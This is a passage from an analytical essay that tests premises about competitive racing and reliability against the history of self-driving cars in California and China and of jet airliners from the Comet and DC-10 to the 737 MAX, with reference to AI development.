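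The racing models and the reputation models differ in whether they assume a late but more reliable rival can take the first firm's customers. In the racing models it cannot, because the order of arrival determines who gets the larger share. In Choi and colleagues' model, the first firm keeps its advantage as long as its product is safe, and in Hill and Stein's, the runner-up cannot win the larger share of credit by doing better work. In the reputation models, customers leave a firm that disappoints them, even if it arrived first.

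Customers will leave a less reliable product only if switching is easy and they can see the difference in reliability, which premise 4 says they cannot do in time. The Comet, the first jet airliner in service, lost its lead after a series of crashes. Choi and colleagues expect early leads in AI to last longer, because users' corrections help a developer improve its model and a personal AI agent that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace. They also cite economists who think user data gives less of an advantage where rivals can get the same data or where extra data soon stops helping. If those economists are right and switching stays easy, AI developers have less to gain from releasing early and more to lose from an unreliable product.

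## Autonomous driving and experience split among rivals

Since September 2014, companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads have needed a permit and had to report their miles every year. Few other industries have a public record of how many firms entered and how much experience each one gained. The rush of entrants should have brought the first demonstration sooner if premise 1 applies to driving, and left each firm with fewer miles to learn from if premise 2 does.

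### The demonstrations came before the crowd

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran three contests for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert route, and the best travelled a little over 7 miles. In October 2005, five of 23 finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007, six of 11 finished a course through a mock town, where they had to merge, park and give way to other cars.

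The contests are the strongest evidence for premise 1 from the history of self-driving cars, because many teams tried different designs at once and went from failure to success in 19 months. But five vehicles finished the same contest, which suggests that the teams had been waiting for the same advances in sensors and software. If so, having more teams saved little time. Most of the leading teams came from universities and were competing for a government prize, with no product to sell.

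Google hired leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, which had won the second and third contests, and started its own project in 2009. In October 2015 one of its cars, with no steering wheel or pedals, carried a blind man alone through Austin, Texas. Waymo counts this as the first fully driverless ride on public roads. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By August 2024 Waymo was selling 100,000 rides a week. The project took about six years to reach the Austin demonstration and another five to open a service to the public.

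Google had few rivals for most of those first six years. When California's permit rules took effect, three companies held permits: Google with 25 cars, and Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen's American arm with two each. Fortune's *Who's Winning the Self-Driving Car Race?* (2018) describes most traditional carmakers as rushing in after Waymo and Uber had started, for fear that cheap robotaxis would replace car ownership and leave them supplying the hardware. Most rivals entered after Google had shown what its cars could do, so they cannot have sped up that demonstration. They could have affected the later move from demonstration to dependable service.

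### Sixty-four permits, two real fleets

California's Department of Motor Vehicles counted 62 companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who can take over (California DMV, 2019). It counted 64 a year later (California DMV, 2020), and the number has fallen ever since.

| Date of count | Companies with a test permit | Test miles in the latest reporting year |
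|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 62 | 2.05 million |
| February 2020 | 64 | 2.88 million |
| February 2021 | 55 | nearly 2 million |
| Early 2022 | 50 | 4.1 million |
| Early 2023 | 43 | 5.7 million |
| February 2024 | 38 | 9.07 million |
| January 2025 | 31 | 4.5 million |
| October 2026 | 26 | more than 9 million |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from news reports of California DMV releases by CollisionWeek (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California*, 2021), the Los Angeles news site dot.LA, and Self Drive News (*California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone*). The later figures come from the department's own publications, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and its current list of permit holders (2026).

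These miles cover testing only and exclude those driven under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer the technology to the public. The omission became large once Waymo's service grew. Reported test miles halved in the year to November 2024, yet Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco alone in 2024.

The number of permits greatly overstates the competition. Brown (2019) found in *Who Is Winning the Race to Autonomy?* that only 28 of the 48 companies that reported on 2018 had driven any autonomous miles in the state. Waymo drove 1.2 million of the 2.05 million miles, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), drove 447,621. The other 26 drove about 400,000 in total, an average of about 15,000 each. Economists sometimes convert unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal firms by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives about 2.5 firms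 for 2018.

The next year was similar. The technology news site VentureBeat reported 1.45 million miles for Waymo and 831,040 for Cruise, together 79% of the total. Pony.ai, a startup that also tests in China, followed with 174,845. Apple drove 7,544 miles and Tesla 12.

The entrants did not take miles away from Waymo, the leader. Its California mileage rose from 352,000 in 2017 to 1.2 million in 2018 and 1.45 million in 2019, while the number of permits was approaching its peak. The worked example of split experience assumed a fixed number of miles to share out, but California's total quadrupled in a single year. Each entrant brought its own staff and money. Ford paid $1 billion for a large stake in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh startup, in 2017. In 2018, SoftBank, a Japanese investor, put $2.25 billion into Cruise, and GM added $1.1 billion.

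Premise 2 describes the followers much better. To show that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, a company would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury. At its 2019 pace in California, Pony.ai would have needed 22 years to drive that far. In his 2020 column *Self-Driving Vehicle Technology*, the management scholar Michael Cusumano estimated carmakers' spending at $16 billion or more and blamed the slow progress partly on fragmentation. He argued that the more the firms' sensors and software differed, the less usable data each firm had.

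Companies also learn different things from different kinds of driving. By early 2020 Tesla's customers had driven nearly 2 billion miles with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, while Waymo's test cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads. Waymo opened a driverless service that year, years before Tesla carried passengers without a human driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Waymo called the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has an obvious interest in that view, and the company's refusal to use lidar, which maps the surroundings with lasers, may explain part of Tesla's delay. Still, a hundred times the mileage did not put Tesla ahead, probably because a supervising driver prevents many of the failures that engineers need to see.

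### Why takeovers are a poor measure

For years the best-known measure of progress was miles driven between disengagements, most of which are takeovers by a safety driver. In 2018 Waymo reported one every 11,017 miles, Cruise one every 5,205 and Apple one every 1.1 miles. Uber's drivers took over more than twice per mile. Several things besides reliability affect these gaps.

Each company decides how cautious its drivers should be and which roads they use. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before co-founding Aurora, asked whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads could be compared with 100 miles in Pittsburgh. Aurora has its drivers take over before situations its software cannot yet handle. A company that follows this policy strictly will report more disengagements than one that has the same software but applies the policy loosely.

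Changes in testing procedures can look like technical progress. Cruise went from one disengagement per 7,635 miles in the first half of 2019 to one per 20,110 in the second, and attributed the improvement to new testing procedures as well as better software. Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported one per 205 miles in 2018 and one per 18,050 in 2019. Its 2019 rate was better than Waymo's one per 13,219, but Baidu had four cars in the state and recorded only six disengagements.

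Disengagement figures can show that a system is far from ready, but they cannot rank the leaders. Cruise, second in the 2018 table, later had one of the industry's worst crashes. The California DMV has always said that its reports are not meant for comparing companies. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), it proposed replacing disengagements with other data, including hard braking, traffic violations, cars that become stuck, and miles driven in both testing and deployment. The mileage would matter most because outsiders could use it to calculate failure rates for every operator.

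### Three firms that left

Uber came closest to racing openly. It hired robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon in 2015 and in August 2016 bought Otto, a startup founded by former members of Google's project. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sued for theft of trade secrets, and Uber settled in 2018 for about $245 million. In a message shown at the trial, Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski told Uber's chief executive that they were in a race and needed to win it.

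On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and so could not predict her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms.

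The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Investigators did not say that rivalry caused any of this, and a company can be careless without rivals. But Uber's managers believed they were behind in a race, and they removed a safeguard while their cars still needed frequent help. Premise 3 looks more likely to be right about testing here than in the other two exits. Uber stopped testing in California and, in December 2020, sold the unit to Aurora.

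Argo AI left the industry without a serious crash, so there was no official finding. Ford and Volkswagen, its main owners, stopped funding it in October 2022, five months after it had begun driving without safety drivers in Miami and Austin. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles were still a long way off. There is no sign that Argo rushed. Its owners gave up because reliable deployment was taking too long and costing too much, and a leader some years ahead must have made the remaining market look smaller.

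Cruise is the hardest case to judge. In 2017 it reported 22 collisions over 132,000 miles in California, about 19 times Waymo's rate of three over 350,000 miles. GM pointed out that Cruise drove in San Francisco's busiest streets and that most of the collisions were minor and not its cars' fault. By 2023 Cruise was driving 63% of the miles in California's driverless tests, compared with Waymo's 36%, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024).

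On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, finding that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Federal road safety regulators later fined Cruise $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports, and in a settlement with the Justice Department Cruise admitted submitting a false report.

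Company insiders told the *New York Times* in November 2023 that Cruise had put speed ahead of safety in its contest with Waymo. This is direct evidence of rivalry, but the insiders were explaining a disaster after it happened. The crash followed an unusual sequence of events that more months of testing might or might not have produced. The concealment is easier to explain by competitive pressure, since a company in no hurry has less to lose from a pause. GM ended its funding in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

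Smaller firms disappeared too. Drive.ai ran out of money and Apple bought it. AAA Weekly's *Waymo and Handful of Other Startups Continue to Dominate the Sector* (2019) reported that Roadstar.ai, tenth of the 28 companies in the 2018 rankings, had virtually ceased to exist by June 2019, after it dismissed a founder over alleged fraud and invented data.

Most firms seem to have delayed their launches rather than rush to meet their schedules. In 2018, Zoox aimed to have a car ready for passengers in 2020, GM planned a ride service for late 2019 using cars with no steering wheel, and Renault-Nissan promised full autonomy by 2022. All three missed their dates. Models of release timing predict early launches when being first is very valuable, and many people in the industry believed it was. But a robotaxi firm that launches too soon is likely to have a crash in public within months, and that risk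 may have kept most firms cautious.

### The position at the end of 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. It had nearly 4,000 cars in September 2026 and gives more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, compared with roughly 180 for Waymo.

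*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found a similar result for an earlier period, July 2021 to December 2024. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies then had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read every account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, which is one reason to distrust a single figure for a system's reliability.

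IIHS estimated that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as the 82% that Waymo reports over five times the distance. A Duane curve with an exponent of 0.5 would have cut the failure rate by more than half over that fivefold increase. New cities and differences in method may hide some improvement. Many of the remaining crashes are also outside Waymo's control. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The total crash rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the software is still improving, because it includes other drivers' mistakes.

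Freeways exposed a weakness that those miles had not. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing, but in May 2026 its cars drove into construction zones. Waymo stopped the rides and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July.

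On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, but construction zones are common, Waymo had known about the fault for months, and its first repair had failed. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not made up for Waymo's lack of freeway experience.

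Tesla's robotaxi mileage is growing fast from a small base. Tesla had driven 1 million unsupervised miles by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). For one week in late October, its cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin, but Waymo was still driving seven times as far each week nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but did not say whether the total includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). If it does not, Tesla averaged about 700,000 miles a week between the two announcements. In California, Tesla is allowed to test only with a safety driver.

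Zoox, which Amazon owns, had about 100 vehicles in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). It charges for rides in Las Vegas. In July, federal regulators allowed it to deploy up to 5,000 of its cars, which have no steering wheel, over two years. By November it had a California deployment permit, but it needs separate approval from the state's utilities commission before it can charge fares there.

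### Who checks the safety figures

No national rule requires operators to report their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. IIHS also had records of 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that were serious enough for a police report, but it had no mileage for either company. The Waymo rate is only partly independent of the company, because the researchers counted the crashes themselves but used Waymo's mileage.

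Tesla's 10 million miles would be enough for a useful comparison if outsiders knew which miles had no supervisor and which crashes happened during them. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, so a large difference in either direction would show. Until those details are available, a passenger in Austin, where both companies operate, can look up a crash rate for one service but only a mileage total for Tesla's, which is an example of premise 4.

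Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that constant changes to the software and cars make Waymo's totals hard to interpret. He also thinks a company planning to expand should be far safer than human drivers.

### China's several operators

China offers a partial comparison because no single company dominates there as Waymo does in the United States. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all run paid driverless services. Baidu got permission for driverless commercial rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, less than two years after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. In November 2025, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its busiest weeks, about as many as Waymo gave each week that spring.

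Baidu reached paid service with much less testing than Waymo. Its cars had driven 1.8 million miles in 23 Chinese cities by early 2020, a tenth of Waymo's total. Three rivals with little testing experience all reached paid service soon after the leader, so split experience alone does not seem to have decided the outcome. They probably gained from coming later, since Waymo had shown what was possible and engineers carried knowledge between firms. For example, a former chief architect of Baidu and a former Google engineer founded Pony.ai.

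Baidu's safety claims come from the company itself, and outside researchers have no study comparable to the IIHS one to test them against. City governments decide where each company may drive and when it may remove staff from its cars, so the timing of a launch reflects official policy as well as engineering. China therefore provides good evidence that several firms can reach deployment at the same time, but almost no evidence about their failure rates.

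### Rivals or patient money

Competition from rivals may explain part of Waymo's lead. GM bought Cruise and Uber bought Otto in 2016, and Google turned its project into a separate company that December. Waymo's California test miles more than tripled in 2018, the year SoftBank and GM were investing heavily in Cruise. Enthusiasm for the whole field may also have helped Waymo raise money from outside investors, which it first did in 2020. Without a threat from Uber or GM, Alphabet might have kept the project as research for longer.

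The other explanation is that Alphabet kept funding the project. Google worked on it for years with almost no competition and had produced a driverless ride before most carmakers arrived. Engineers mostly moved in the opposite direction from what the first explanation predicts, with veterans of Google's project co-founding Aurora, Argo, Nuro and Otto. Waymo also did not slow down after it lost its closest rival, Cruise, in October 2023. It drove about 39 million of its first 50 million driverless miles in 2024, the first full year without Cruise. Part of that growth came from a California ruling in August 2023 that let Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco, and perhaps from customers Cruise had left behind. Even so, if Waymo had needed a close competitor to keep it moving, it should have slowed down that year.

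The second account fits the dates better up to 2020. After that the evidence is thinner, because Tesla's arrival may well have hurried Waymo into new cities, but nobody outside Waymo can tell. The waste is easier to see, since Uber, Argo and Cruise spent billions building experience that their owners then sold, wrote off or moved into driver assistance. Little of that experience was freely available to rival engineers beyond the public findings on two crashes.

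## Airliners and learning from rivals' accidents

Self-driving companies learn little from one another's failures. Aircraft makers learn much more, because governments investigate serious crashes, publish the causes and can order every operator to fix a fault. Aviation is therefore the most likely place to find an answer to premise 2, if there is one. It is also a good place to check premise 3, the claim that fear of a rival cuts testing short, because accident inquiries have made public company files that would otherwise have stayed private.

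### The Comet

De Havilland, a British manufacturer, began designing the Comet in September 1946 and flew the first one in July 1949. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Several companies had wanted to be first, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Avro's Jetliner first flew only two weeks after the Comet but never went into production.

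The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold in about 50% more pressure than usual. Cabin pressure rises and falls on every flight, and this repeated stretching can crack metal at a stress far below the one that would break it in a single pull. Engineers call this fatigue.

The rules required the Comet's cabin to survive 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent damage, and De Havilland tested it at twice the working pressure. In 1953, when British regulators proposed new fatigue tests, the company put a section of cabin through another 16,000 cycles of pressure before it cracked at the corner of a window. This reassured the company, which expected a Comet to make only 10,000 flights. Its mistake was to reuse a section from the earlier strength test. The overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which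 made it more resistant to fatigue than the same metal on aircraft in service.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee modified the aircraft to guard against every cause it could imagine, including fire, which it considered the most likely. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21. Government researchers then submerged a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 it had flown before the test.

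By then the BOAC fleet had flown almost 25,000 hours, but total hours were a poor guide to this fault. Unlike the failures on a Duane curve, fatigue in an uncorrected design becomes more common as each aircraft ages, so a thousand new aircraft could fly without any sign of it. The useful figure was the number of flights made by the most heavily used Comets.

The Comet is weak evidence for premise 3. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records no suggestion that anyone wilfully took unnecessary risks, and concludes that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice. Resuming flights with no cause established looks hasty now, but the ministry's safety advisers supported it on the grounds that everything humanly possible had been done, and the advice quoted in the report gives no commercial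 reason.

De Havilland published its findings in its own magazine and discussed them with foreign manufacturers, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, so its rivals got the results for free. Government researchers kept testing old fuselages and published that work too, including a study of window cracks, *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962). From 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

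The Boeing 707 had a "fail-safe" structure, designed to stop cracks from spreading and to shift the load to other parts if one broke. Boeing may have thought of this without the Comet inquiry, since its prototype flew in July 1954, before the hearings began. Either way, the Comet lost its head start. The redesigned Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the 707 followed 22 days later.

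### The DC-10 and the TriStar

In the late 1960s Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas designed very similar three-engined, wide-bodied jets for the same airlines. McDonnell Douglas entered the competition three months after Lockheed but drafted its first blueprints in six months, while Lockheed took nine. Time's *Catching the Bus* reported at the time that American Airlines was about to give McDonnell Douglas the first order, worth $750 million. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service in August 1971, eight months before Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar.

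The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so cabin pressure pushed them open and only the latches held them shut. A door failed in a ground test in 1970, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin collapsed the floor above it. This disrupted the flight controls, whose cables ran beneath the floor, but the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate aircraft, found that the latches had not engaged properly. According to its report, *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada*, the design also let the door appear closed when it was not.

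The FAA would normally have responded with an airworthiness directive, a public order that legally requires owners to modify their aircraft by a deadline. The agency's head instead made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas, which sent repair instructions only to owners of DC-10s. According to the encyclopedia entry *DC-10 Case*, a directive would have drawn attention to the fault and given Lockheed an advantage, and the FAA then had a duty to promote the industry as well as police it. Two weeks after the accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor that built the doors, wrote a memo warning that more doors would open in flight.

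On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris, and all 346 people on board died. *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, lists the same sequence of a badly locked door, sudden loss of pressure and loss of control. A second BEA account notes that the floor was lightly loaded in 1972 but heavily loaded in 1974. The official report, reproduced in *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), says the risks had been evident nineteen months earlier and that no effective correction had followed.

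The case supports premise 3 only in part. McDonnell Douglas drew up its design quickly, but nothing in these accounts shows that it shortened its tests because of Lockheed. The better evidence comes from after the first failure, when concern about a rival's advantage helped keep the fault from the public. The DC-10 shows that competition can reduce how much rivals learn from one another, because a firm loses sales when it admits a fault.

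After the Paris crash, the FAA in 1975 ordered changes to the floors or vents of wide-bodied jets, including those of McDonnell Douglas's rivals. The industry learned less from the crash about doors. In 1989 a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a cargo door in flight, and nine passengers died. FAA's *Boeing 747-122* traces the door's loss to an electrical fault that moved the latches towards the open position, and reports that investigators also blamed Boeing and the FAA for responding slowly to an earlier door opening.

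Lockheed gained little from the TriStar's better safety record. The DC-10 outsold it, partly because trouble at Rolls-Royce, Lockheed's engine supplier, had delayed the TriStar. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the early 1980s after building 250 TriStars. Airlines are expert buyers, so premise 4 should be weak in this market, but an airline that has trained its crews and bought spare parts cannot switch cheaply when a crash reveals a difference in safety.

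### The 737 MAX

To sell an airliner, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which records that the regulator accepts the design. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect, which determines how much evidence they must produce. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies only to catastrophic failures. For a new version of an old design, the manufacturer can seek an amended certificate, which may let it keep older features that a new aircraft could not have. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

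Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, with new engines expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. Boeing had planned to design a new aircraft to replace its 737. In the spring of 2011 the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing that he was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In August Boeing launched the 737 MAX, a version of the existing 737 with new engines. An analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

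The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a bad reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a bad reading set it off again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157.

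Most of what outsiders know about Boeing's decisions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on about 600,000 pages of records. It contains the best evidence for premise 3 in aviation:

- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the work of retesting the aircraft's electronics, and it considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator.
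- Managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight.
- In a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA.
- In 2013 staff agreed to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training.
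- In 2015 an employee who acted for the FAA inside Boeing asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. The design did not change.

Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, so it did not treat MCAS as critical to safety, and the FAA examined the system less closely. Airlines could switch to the MAX more cheaply if their pilots did not need simulator training. Boeing rejected a backup speed indicator in 2013 partly because it might have made that training necessary.

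The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after two crashes and were looking for failures. They also offer another explanation, that Boeing's priorities shifted from engineering to finance after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Boeing was not short of money for tests, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, about six times the estimated saving from not designing a new aircraft. The schedule was not unusually short either. Boeing took five and a half years from launch to certification, about as long as de Havilland took to design the Comet and put it into service. Still, Boeing chose the MAX over a new design because of Airbus, and many of the later compromises came from trying to make the MAX resemble the old 737.

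Rivals had little to learn about the technical fault, because the A320 had carried three such sensors since the 1980s. The larger failure was in passing on what Boeing knew. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who approved the removal did not know that the system had become more powerful. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have more than 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came before the software was ready.

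### How one firm's accident reaches its rivals

Under an international convention, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that certified the design takes part. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Investigators publish a final report that any manufacturer can read. Regulators turn the findings into airworthiness directives for existing aircraft and new design rules for future ones, as the British did with fatigue tests in 1956.

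Investigating crashes is not enough when there are few of them, so aviation also collects reports of near misses, which give everyone many more events to learn from. American pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Reporters avoid punishment in most cases, and the FAA never learns their names. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that analysts pool these reports to look for early signs of accidents, and that people might not report at all without anonymity.

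Since the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have also worked together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members study past accidents, rank possible remedies by how many deaths each would have prevented, and voluntarily adopt the best ones. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American airline flights by 80% in ten years, and the FAA reports a fall of 83% from 1998 to 2008. Part of that fall came from airlines replacing old aircraft with safer ones.

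These arrangements work partly because airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals. A crash at one airline also frightens passengers away from others, so each has a reason to help its rivals avoid one. Manufacturers share this interest, but it is weaker when a fault affects only one model, as with the DC-10's door. Companies therefore share information most reliably when a public body can compel them to, and least reliably between the first warning of a fault and the first fatal crash.

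### Safer jets from fewer makers

Airbus publishes yearly accident statistics that divide jets into four generations. Early jets such as the Comet and the 707 had several fatal accidents per million flights. The second generation, which includes the DC-10 and the TriStar, had a little under one. The third generation, jets with electronic displays that began to arrive in the early 1980s, brought the rate down to about 0.2. The fourth generation began in 1988 with the A320, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and this generation's rate is about 0.1 or lower. Across all types, the airline association IATA put the risk of death at 0.11 per million flights in a 2022 report, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards*.

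One design can depart far from the trend. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights, a rate close to that of the first jets sixty years earlier.

In the 1950s and 1960s, de Havilland, Sud Aviation, Vickers, Douglas, Convair and Boeing all sold jet airliners in the West, and Lockheed joined them in the 1970s. Boeing and Airbus now make nearly all the large ones. Accident rates kept falling as firms left, so reliability does not seem to have depended on a steady supply of entrants.

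Premise 2 could explain this, because with fewer models, each one accumulates more service experience. The first Comets had about 25,000 hours of airline service before regulators grounded them, while the A320 family has made well over 100 million flights. But most of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Airlines also gained better engines, navigation, weather forecasts, pilot training and terrain warnings, so the accident rates don't isolate the effect of having fewer makers.

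Most of the firms that left the airliner market did not leave because their aircraft were dangerous. Convair and Lockheed left after heavy losses, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing. De Havilland did lose the market because of its crashes, but it is one clear case among many exits, so customers do not seem to have improved safety mainly by abandoning unsafe manufacturers.

China's state-owned COMAC is the latest company to enter the large airliner market. Its C919 began carrying passengers in 2023, fifteen years after the company was founded. COMAC could buy Western engines, read decades of published reports on jet accidents and follow design rules that required fatigue tests of the cabin. De Havilland, which put the first jet airliner into service, had no such reports or fatigue rules. Despite these advantages, COMAC took much longer than de Havilland's five and a half years, partly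 because the standard of proof had risen so much.

### When airlines could enter freely

Before 1978 a federal board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out those controls, and dozens of new airlines started up. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force. Deregulation is closer to an experiment than the manufacturers' history is, because the number of competitors changed for a political reason. But the new competitors were airlines, which buy their aircraft from the same few makers, so their entry can't be used to test whether new competitors speed up aircraft design.

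In *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, Barnett and Higgins (1989) compared the chance of dying on a randomly chosen domestic jet flight from 1979 to 1986 on established airlines and on airlines that had entered jet service since deregulation. It was 1 in 11.8 million on the established airlines and 1 in 870,000, nearly 14 times as high, on the new ones. Across all airlines it was 1 in 7.4 million.

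Those three figures imply that entrants operated about 5% of the flights but raised the average risk by about 60%. Almost all of the entrants' risk came from two crashes, Air Florida's in Washington in 1982 and Midwest Express's in Milwaukee in 1985. With one crash fewer, their risk would still have been about seven times that of the established airlines, but a comparison based on two crashes could easily have turned out differently. Kanafani and Keeler (1989), in *New Entrants and Safety*, examined wider evidence, including maintenance spending and inspection results, and found no significant difference between new and established airlines.

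Competition can reduce profits, and *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examines whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. It follows 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compares each one's accident rate with its previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs). Airlines with lower margins had more accidents the following year, and the link was stronger among smaller airlines. Using the previous year's margin helps rule out accidents as the cause of the low profits. The result fits the argument that firms protect their reputations only while they earn enough to make it worthwhile. It does not show that deregulation made flying more dangerous, because the data include two decades in which airlines faced little new competition.

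Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) later extended the analysis to 2002 and again found the link mainly among small carriers. Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents and incidents were most likely when profits were close to an airline's target. Managers who can just reach a target may be more tempted to save on safety than those far above or below it. If so, the number of competitors matters less than whether an airline's managers think saving on safety will let them meet the target.

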